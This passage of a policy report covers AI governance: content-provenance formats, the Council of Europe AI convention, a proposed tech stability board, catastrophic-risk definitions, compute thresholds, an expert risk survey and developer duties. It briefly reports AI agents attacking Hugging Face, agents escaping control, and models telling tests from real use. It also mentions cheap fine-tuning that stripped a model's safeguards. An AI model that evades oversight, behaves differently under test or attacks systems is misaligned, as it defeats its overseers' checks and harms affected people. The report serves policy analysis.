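The standard that ordinary people are most likely to notice concerns content provenance. Suppose a French film-maker generates a short video and posts it on a platform in China. The generator uses Content Credentials, a format developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The mark works as follows:

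1. The generator writes a record stating that an AI model made the video.
2. It computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. The receiving platform recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of those it trusts.

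If everything matches, the platform can label the video with confidence. But Chinese platforms have to look for the hidden label required by China's national standard, a metadata field named "AIGC" that holds the provider's identity and a number for the content. A platform that reads only this field will find nothing in the French file, even though the French generator recorded the video's origin with near certainty. If the film-maker declares that the video is synthetic, the platform marks it as possible AI content. If the film-maker says nothing but the platform's own detector finds traces of AI, the platform marks the video as suspected AI content. If the detector also fails, viewers see no label.

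Likewise, a Chinese video with a correct "AIGC" field has no Content Credentials, so a European tool that looks only for those will report that the video has no record of origin.

The simplest remedy is for every generator to write both records. Another is a translator, a program that reads one format and writes the other. Because a translator cannot produce the original signer's signature, it has to check the French record and then sign the new one itself, so viewers must trust the translator as well as the generator. The third remedy is a common format that everyone translates into.

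The number of formats determines which remedy needs the fewest translators. Translating directly between every pair of *n* formats, in both directions, takes *n*(*n* − 1) translators. Adding a common format takes 2*n*, because each of the *n* formats needs one translator into it and one out of it. Two formats need 2 translators directly but 4 through a common format, so China and the C2PA would gain little from inventing a third. Five formats need 20 directly and 10 through a common format, and ten need 90 and 20. A new international standard is therefore much more useful if many countries are about to write their own than if most will adopt one of the two that exist.

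A shared file format would still leave disagreement about which certificate issuers to trust. If a European company issued the certificate but is not on the Chinese platform's list of trusted issuers, the platform can read the record but has no reason to believe it. Engineers can agree on a format fairly easily, but it is a political decision whether to accept certificates from a foreign company, perhaps one controlled by a hostile government. Governments could make that decision through an agreement to recognise each other's issuers.

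Platforms also often remove metadata when they compress a video. An invisible watermark can survive compression and point to a stored copy of the record, but reading it requires a detector. If the provider gives its detector to every platform in the world, somebody will use it to test alterations until one removes the watermark. If the provider keeps the detector and lets platforms send files for checking, foreign users' videos pass through its computers. The second arrangement seems safer for public posts, but not for private messages.

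### A treaty on rights

Spillovers between countries are, on their own, a weak justification for international rules on matters such as unfair hiring. The better argument for a treaty is that the government itself may violate the right the treaty protects. A national law restrains a government only until its majority changes the law. Subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level of government able to make them well, does little to help a person whose complaint is against that level.

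The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, drew up the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signatories are bound only after they ratify it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, none had ratified it.

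Parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems respect equality and privacy, that someone is accountable for harm, and that people affected by an important decision get enough information to challenge it. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each party writes its own law to meet these obligations and reports to a conference of the parties, but the convention does not create a court or impose fines.

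The convention's requirements depend on who uses the AI. If a welfare office uses a language model to help decide who gets housing support, the convention applies, and a rejected applicant must have a way to complain. If a private bank does the same with loans, the state may either apply the convention's rules to the bank or address the risk through other measures, and it declares which it has chosen. If an intelligence service uses the model to select people for surveillance, the state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although its other obligations under international law remain. The convention excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on systems not yet available for use.

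These exemptions helped bring in countries that would otherwise have stayed away, including the United States, but they also leave out some of the uses most dangerous to rights. For an EU country, the convention adds little to the AI Act's rules on commercial systems. It could matter much more in a country with no AI statute, where ratification would oblige the government to write one or show that existing law is enough.

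### Help for countries with little capacity

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, without a vote and with more than 140 co-sponsors. Like other resolutions of this kind, it is not binding and came with no money. The secretary-general, António Guterres, later asked for a voluntary fund of $3 billion to pay for skills, data and computing power.

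In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai, to help poorer countries use AI and to coordinate national strategies and rules. Japan seeks to work with some of the same countries through the Hiroshima Friends Group and joint projects in Southeast Asia. The United States mostly offers to export American AI systems.

A country that accepts such help may also adopt the donor's rules. If its ministry trains staff on Chinese models and labels content in the Chinese format, switching formats later will be expensive. The same is true of American or Japanese help. Competition between donors can benefit recipients by letting them bargain, but it hurts them when each donor teaches a different way to test the same model, because a small regulator may have only three or four people to learn any of these methods.

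Money and training also do not give a country a say in international discussions. 春夏冬 reports that Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the discussion on protecting young people online at the G7 digital ministers' meeting of October 2026. Only the G7 and the OECD took part in the discussion on frontier model security, although ministers described the risks as global.

### One central body or many

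In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp discussed the trade-offs that Cihon and Kemp describe in *Fragmentation and the Future*, and also warned that a poorly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation because governments would find it hard to replace. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being, and advised governments to watch whether the separate bodies were starting to coordinate by themselves.

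In political science, a regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 to describe the rules on plant genetic resources, where farming, environmental and patent agreements all covered the same seeds. Robert Keohane and Victor applied it to climate change in 2011. They argued that a loose complex can work better than a single treaty, because governments can move ahead on one part without agreeing on the rest and can adapt more easily when conditions change. A complex can also become chaotic, with institutions that contradict one another.

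Overlaps between international bodies let powerful states choose their forum. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries were dissatisfied with patent and copyright protection under the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries could block their proposals. They took the subject to the trade negotiations, and in 1994 obtained a binding agreement that governments could enforce with trade sanctions. This made the law far stronger, on terms that many poorer countries had resisted. A central body would have made that move harder. But central bodies can also deadlock, as the World Trade Organization did in the general round of negotiations it opened in 2001 and never completed.

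A similar pattern is already visible in AI. The United States works through the G7 and the network of institutes, and voted against the UN panel's membership. China prefers the UN and its own proposed organisation. Each country can be constructive in the forums it prefers while staying out of the others, so the number of active bodies greatly overstates how much the two have agreed on.

The four functions do not need to be equally centralised. Two scientific reports on the same subject waste some experts' time, but they let governments check one against the other, and if there were only one report and it fell under political control, governments would have no independent judgement to consult. Several donors can fund training without much harm. But a second, incompatible file format or set of incident categories makes the first less useful. It is probably best to have one format, or very few,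 for data that machines must exchange, and to tolerate overlap almost everywhere else. This requires coordination among existing bodies more than a new organisation with authority over all of them.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In mid-September 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that a global "technology stability" body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, took the idea to counterparts from the G20 and then the G7. The board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). La Presse Canadienne's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026) noted that nobody had yet created or announced such an institution. Bremmer and Suleyman had proposed a body with a very similar name, also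 modelled on the FSB, three years earlier.

Carney knows that model well because he chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up the FSB in 2009 after the financial crisis. The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China, and consults about 70 others through regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Its secretariat is in Basel.

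The Financial Stability Board watches for dangers to the financial system, recommends rules and reviews whether its members have adopted them, but it cannot compel anyone to act. Every year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators then require those banks to hold extra capital. The list matters because each country's regulator already has legal power over its banks and usually wants regulators elsewhere to be strict too.

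An AI board on this pattern would be much easier to create than a treaty organisation or an agency modelled on nuclear inspection, and it could include the United States and China without either giving up any legal authority. But the comparison has several limits:

- The FSB does not approve financial products before banks sell them, so testing models before release would be a different and more intrusive job.
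- Bank supervisors can demand confidential records. Most governments have no authority with similar powers over an AI developer.
- The FSB can update its list of banks once a year, whereas a developer may release several important models within that time.
- Leaders created the FSB when a crisis had already cost all of them dearly. They do not yet agree that AI needs a comparable body.

If the board tested a Californian company's model and found its safeguards inadequate, the EU's AI Office could use the finding to keep the model off the European market. American officials could not rely on it to stop the release, because federal reviews before release were still voluntary in December 2026. The finding would have only as much force as domestic law gave it, and the least in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. If Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act, the same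 finding might lead to a temporary suspension.

The board could still do useful work without that power. A common test result would make it harder for a company to reassure one government while being frank with another. Bailey (2026) warned finance ministers about the dangers of frontier AI in August, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, so the FSB is already handling part of the problem within its own field.

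Canada's leadership has been somewhat uneven. Asked in September whether the country was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to its domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Carney and President Xi Jinping agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI governance, but the Canadian account named no coordinating body or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). The next day Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). The global tech stability board still did not exist by 3 December, when Solomon said that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says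 need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

The G7 has so far chosen a smaller step. The French chair's statement after the October ministers' meeting mentioned a dedicated high-level group as one option for linking the G7's separate discussions on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. The group would coordinate officials but would not test models. The statement favoured using existing work, including that of the institutes' network, the standards bodies and the Hiroshima reporting framework.

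### The European Union's renewed push

EU officials returned to the idea of a global pact after the American elections of November 2026. They hoped that a weakened President Trump and public anger at technology companies would make agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, saw a chance to discuss global governance with the new Congress, though she expected it to take time. Her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She cited the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason, since such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

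The election helps the EU less than this suggests. The president conducts American foreign policy, and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Democrats can hold hearings, fund testing and impose domestic duties like Europe's if they overcome or avoid a veto, but they cannot take the United States into a pact the president opposes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted by EconoTimes. In September, twenty countries called at the UN for stronger oversight while the United States rejected any push for regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

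Choosing a forum is also difficult. The G7 leaves out China, and the United States distrusts the UN's role. The G20 includes both countries, and Britain, which holds its presidency in 2027, plans to make AI a central subject. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use the presidency to seek safeguards against losing control of powerful AI, but only if Washington and Beijing take part. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block a strong text.

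Sharing information about incidents looks like the most achievable first step. At the Shenzhen summit, Carney proposed sharing lessons from incidents, the G7 chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to them, and the Commission is already collecting details from AI companies under the AI Act. A government can take part without accepting anyone else's limits on its industry, and even one that rejects global governance has reason to want a warning when another country's agents escape control.

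## What counts as a catastrophic risk

Special rules for catastrophic risk are more burdensome than an exchange of warnings between governments, so a law that imposes them has to define both the harm it aims to prevent and the models it covers. A legislature that wants to prevent an attack that kills thousands, for example, needs a practical way to identify in advance the models that could contribute to one.

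### From fifty casualties to a million deaths

Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. That means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

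- Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- Escape the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same numbers and the same three routes to harm. Under the Act, a fall in share value does not count as property damage. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

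An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 victims, according to the California State Assembly, and the New York State Senate originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 or more. The lower final number seems to have been negotiated, since no scientific finding separates a disaster with 60 victims from one with 110.

The EU's definition of systemic risk, as worded in SpringLex's *Article 51*, contains no numbers. It covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These risks must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products built on a model.

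Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) use a far higher cut-off in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts to estimate the likelihood of various harms.

| Source | Harm to people | Financial harm | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Single incident, three routes to harm |
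| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Single incident, three routes to harm |
| EU AI Act | No number | No number | Must stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion in losses | Also counts harms such as a global collapse of democracy |

The word "catastrophic" therefore covers events of very different sizes. An attack that killed 51 people could meet California's definition but would rank only as "substantial" on the experts' five-level scale, two levels below "catastrophic". The experts' financial cut-off is much easier to reach than their cut-off for deaths. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but caused more than $100 billion in damage, and an economic shock of that size would count as a catastrophe in the study even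 if nobody died.

California's list of routes also excludes some large harms. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property would not meet the condition about human oversight if a hacker closely supervised the model during the attack. Bad medical advice that killed 60 people in 60 separate conversations would not be a single incident. The EU's wording could cover both cases if the harm came from the abilities of the most advanced models, but a company can't easily predict what officials will consider a significant effect on the market.

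### How to calculate training compute

Officials cannot tell from these descriptions of harm which models to examine, so the American and European laws rely mainly on training compute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

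According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it, and can use the notification to contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria it may consider, listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's size, its training data and its kinds of input and output.

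For some large language models that are "dense", meaning that they use all their parameters for every piece of text, the European Commission (2025) gives a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (which the Commission writes as P), and D is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and tracing the error back through the network to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

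A dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than three times the EU threshold but a little over a third of California's. A model with the same number of parameters would pass the EU threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 16,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of it would take about 65 days to train this model.

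A provider's estimate has to be accurate to within 30%. An error of that size wouldn't affect the example, because the true figure would still lie between the two thresholds. It can matter near a threshold, where a provider could report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true amount was 1.17 × 10²⁵.

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure against the chips the developer has rented or bought. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider these advantages when it reviews the law's definitions, which it must do every year, starting by 1 January 2027. In the EU, the Commission must update its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

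### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

The Commission's 2025 guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold.

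Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ three years later, and would drop below California's threshold while being just as dangerous. The model's design also matters, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, its training compute would fall to about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold too.

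Distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent", lowers the count further. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's provider must count the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly available, but not the compute used to train the parent. For example, a parent with a trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, might generate a trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens in all. Generating the data takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total of 3.2 × 10²⁴ is less than a third of the EU threshold, though the student may have acquired some of the parent's most dangerous skills. The RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended definition does not mention them.

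In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, such as programming exercises, and developers strengthen whatever produced the successful attempts. SB 53 expressly counts the compute this uses. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This seems to include the attempts, although the Commission excludes the training of a separate model to grade them. The 6ND formula measures this compute poorly because a model may generate an enormous number of attempts for each useful adjustment. Two models with the same total compute can also have very different abilities if one developer used far more of it on hacking exercises.

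None of these thresholds counts the computation used to run the model after it is trained. A user can let a model reason for longer or make many attempts at the same task. If each attempt to break into a computer has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one works. Repeated attempts help most where success is obvious, as it usually is in hacking. A novice who asks for 300 different recipes for a pathogen still has to find out which works.

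Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. According to the FAQ, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the example model. The $200 of further training that removed the safeguards from Meta's model in the 2023 influenza experiment would fall far below that limit.

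### Tests of dangerous abilities

A capability threshold avoids these problems because it is based on what the model can do. In the EU, a model can qualify as posing systemic risk based on benchmarks and other technical tests, whatever its training compute. An evaluator might give people a task related to biological weapons and measure how much better they do with the model than with an ordinary internet search.

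*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes several weaknesses of such tests. A test shows only the least that a model can do, because a more skilled user or better software around the model might get more out of it. Abilities are also uneven, so a model could do badly on general biology questions and still be excellent at the one laboratory step that attackers cannot manage alone. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

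Another disadvantage of testing models is that it can't start until a model is at least partly trained. By then, someone could already steal the model or misuse it inside the company developing it. A compute threshold can apply earlier.

Caputo and colleagues would prefer to estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm itself where possible, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. In one of their examples, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Such an estimate has to cover attackers and defences as well as the model. They think the method suits cybersecurity best, because organisations already report attacks, and small AI-enabled attacks will probably come before large ones. They doubt that useful estimates can be made for damage to fundamental rights. They suggest written scenarios for loss of control, because the possible outcomes vary too widely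 to estimate usefully.

Company size is the crudest trigger for regulation. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. This spares small firms the expense, but a developer's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

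The most sensible arrangement is to use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models, and to base the required safeguards on the results. Regulators also need a power like the European Commission's to apply the rules to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. California's SB 53 gives officials no such power, so they would have to wait for the legislature to change the definition.

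### What 272 experts believed

The study by Saeri and colleagues is the broadest recent attempt to compare the dangers of AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons, over the five years to 2030. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

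For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Under business as usual, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With the additional measures, it remained above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

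| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The other two risks above 10% with mitigation were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

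These percentages are averages of what the experts believed about a particular scale, not observed frequencies like the failure rate of an aircraft engine. Engineers can count how many engines fail in a million hours of flight, but nobody has observed many five-year periods with advanced AI and counted the catastrophes. The intervals show how uncertain the average belief is, but not how far that belief may be from the truth.

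The scale affected the answers. After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial cut-off for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because annual damage from some risks already exceeded the lower figure. The level below ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level. An expert who thought mainly of money may have given a much higher answer than one who thought of a million deaths. The mitigation scenario was also vague, so one expert may have imagined voluntary tests and another strict licensing.

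The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its dangers, and these experts rated the dangers they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although at least one used a far stricter definition, with a cut-off of 800 million deaths.

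Readers also can't combine the percentages into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap. A model that helped to make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but only if the risks were independent. The study did not include a question about how likely it was that any catastrophe would occur.

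The comparison between risks is more useful than the percentages. The experts ranked dangerous capabilities and weapons among the gravest risks, and thought mitigation would reduce both substantially. But even that ranking leaves room for disagreement. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of their lists.

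### Whether a separate tier is justified

If a 10% chance of catastrophe were enough to place a risk in the catastrophic-risk tier, three-quarters of the risks in the study would qualify, including false information, and the tier would cover most of AI policy. A separate tier therefore needs a justification beyond severity.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a different approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They also argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud. They therefore favour defences that act after the email is written, such as email filters and secure browsers, which work whichever model wrote it.

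Narayanan and Kapoor call their general strategy resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. They warn that attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands would concentrate power, create single points of failure, and deprive defenders of useful tools. Wang and Barocas also prefer to regulate uses, but make an exception for severe dangers.

This argument is strong for harms that leave time to learn. If a new kind of AI fraud appears, banks can study the first hundred cases and change their procedures before the next thousand. The argument is weaker for a pandemic that kills a million people, because improving procedures afterwards does not reverse the deaths. The slow pace of organisations also gives little protection against a small group of attackers, who can start using a new model the day they obtain it.

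Irreversible harm also weakens the law's usual incentives. A company worth $50 billion that contributed to a disaster costing $1 trillion could pay at most a twentieth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to take care, even if a court could trace the harm to its model.

Waiting for evidence can also fail. Suppose such a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safety rule costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance. The rule would prevent an average of $5 billion in damage a year, so it is worth having. Without it, there would still be a 90% chance of ten years with no disaster, and critics could cite those years as evidence that the worry was unnecessary.

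The result depends on the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If that chance were 0.1% and the rule halved it, the rule would cost $2 billion and prevent only $0.5 billion of damage on average. It pays for itself only if it lowers the chance by more than 0.2 percentage points a year. Many people who disagree about a catastrophic tier probably disagree about the size of that reduction. The Delphi study cannot settle this because its questions did not cover which safeguards work.

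A narrow tier of rules for catastrophic risk still seems justified where nobody could undo or pay for the harm, and where changes to the model would substantially reduce it. Help with biological weapons meets both conditions. Cyberattacks meet them less clearly, because victims can often restore their data and patch their software, though an attack on a hospital or power grid can kill people. Voice-cloning fraud does not meet the conditions. Resilience is valuable even against biological weapons. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check every order for dangerous sequences, which works even if the customer used a model that no law covers.

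### Concentrated power and other slow harms

Three of the five risks that remained above 10% with mitigation would probably develop over years: power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. California's definition leaves these out because it requires a single incident. The EU's definition could include some of them, since it mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole.

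There is a good case for including concentrated power in the tier because it may be very hard to reverse. One expert in the study observed that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which then strengthen their position. Saeri and colleagues also cite an argument that governments and companies have to share power partly because they need people's work and consent. If AI can replace workers, soldiers and officials, strikes and votes may become less effective.

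The 18% figure is weak evidence for any one version of this danger. The experts rated a broad category that included an unfair distribution of benefits as well as concentrated power, so one expert might have been thinking of a dictatorship and another of extreme wealth. Saeri and colleagues concede that, on their scale, a lasting authoritarian regime might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

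A more practical difficulty is deciding what a developer should test. Before a model is released, an evaluator can test whether it will help someone make nerve gas, but not whether its owner will dominate the economy ten years later. Narayanan and Kapoor consider concentrated power and inequality more important than the dramatic catastrophes if AI develops as they expect, but their remedies do not depend on a special class of dangerous models. Saeri and colleagues also point to competition policy and labour protections, which apply to companies and markets. Expensive duties on frontier models might concentrate power further if only the largest developers could afford them.

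Slow harms of this kind may be catastrophic, but competition authorities, labour law and constitutional limits on government are better suited to them than a tier built around testing models. Testing is more useful against an abrupt seizure of power. If a general could use AI agents to replace soldiers who would refuse an unlawful order, the danger would depend partly on what the agents could do and which orders they would obey, and an evaluator could test for both before a government deployed them.

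## Legal duties on developers of the most capable models

The European Union, California and New York have set detailed duties for developers of the most capable models. All three expect a developer to plan how it will manage catastrophic risk, follow the plan and tell officials when something goes wrong. None of them requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model.

The AI Act states its duties in a few short articles, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and completed in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, while companies that don't sign must show this by other means. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually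 Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company to refuse. Companies that refuse can expect more requests for information.

| | EU AI Act | Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers that sign | Developers above the compute threshold; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
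| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | On signing | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

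The European Commission gives providers more time, until 2 August 2027, to make models comply that were already on the market before August 2025.

### From notification to release

A developer first contacts the EU during training, when it notifies the Commission that a model will pass the compute threshold. The Code then sets deadlines for the developer's safety framework. If a company learns on 1 March that its next model will qualify, it has two weeks, until 15 March, to notify the Commission. If it notifies on the last day, it must finish the framework by 12 April and give the AI Office a copy within five working days. It must also finish the framework at least two weeks before release.

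California does not require developers to notify the state about a model before announcing it, so officials may first learn of it from the announcement. New York will require large developers to file a statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services, but the statement identifies the company and its owners, not the models the company is training.

The safety framework is the company's own account of which dangers it looks for, which results would concern it and how it would respond. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their frameworks, though they can leave out trade secrets. They must also review them every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The RAISE Act imposes a similar duty. Under the Code, the EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy, while the public may see only a summary.

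A framework achieves little if nobody inside the company is responsible for it. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. For example, a board committee might oversee risk while the head of a product team owns that product's risks, a risk officer monitors them and internal auditors check everyone's work. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe its internal governance.

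The AI Act requires evaluations before release, including adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make the model misbehave. The Code lists four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company sets a limit in advance on the risk it will accept and should not release a model that exceeds it. It must send the AI Office its report on the model by the release date, or in some cases up to 15 working days later.

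SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a model, and to state how far outside evaluators took part. It does not prescribe any tests. New York's legislature originally went further and prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the March 2026 amendments removed that prohibition.

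Developers also have to protect a model's weights, its trained parameters, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The AI Act requires adequate security for the model and for the physical infrastructure that holds it. Under the Code, a signatory must specify which attackers it intends to keep out, including outside criminals and its own insiders, and maintain the protection until it publishes or deletes the weights. The Code exempts a model less capable than one anybody can already download, since guarding it would achieve very little. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer has to describe its security in the framework and then follow it.

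### Incidents, whistleblowers and audits

The laws differ most over what a developer must report after release. The Code turns the AI Act's "without undue delay" into four deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights.
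- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because the attacker may still be at work.

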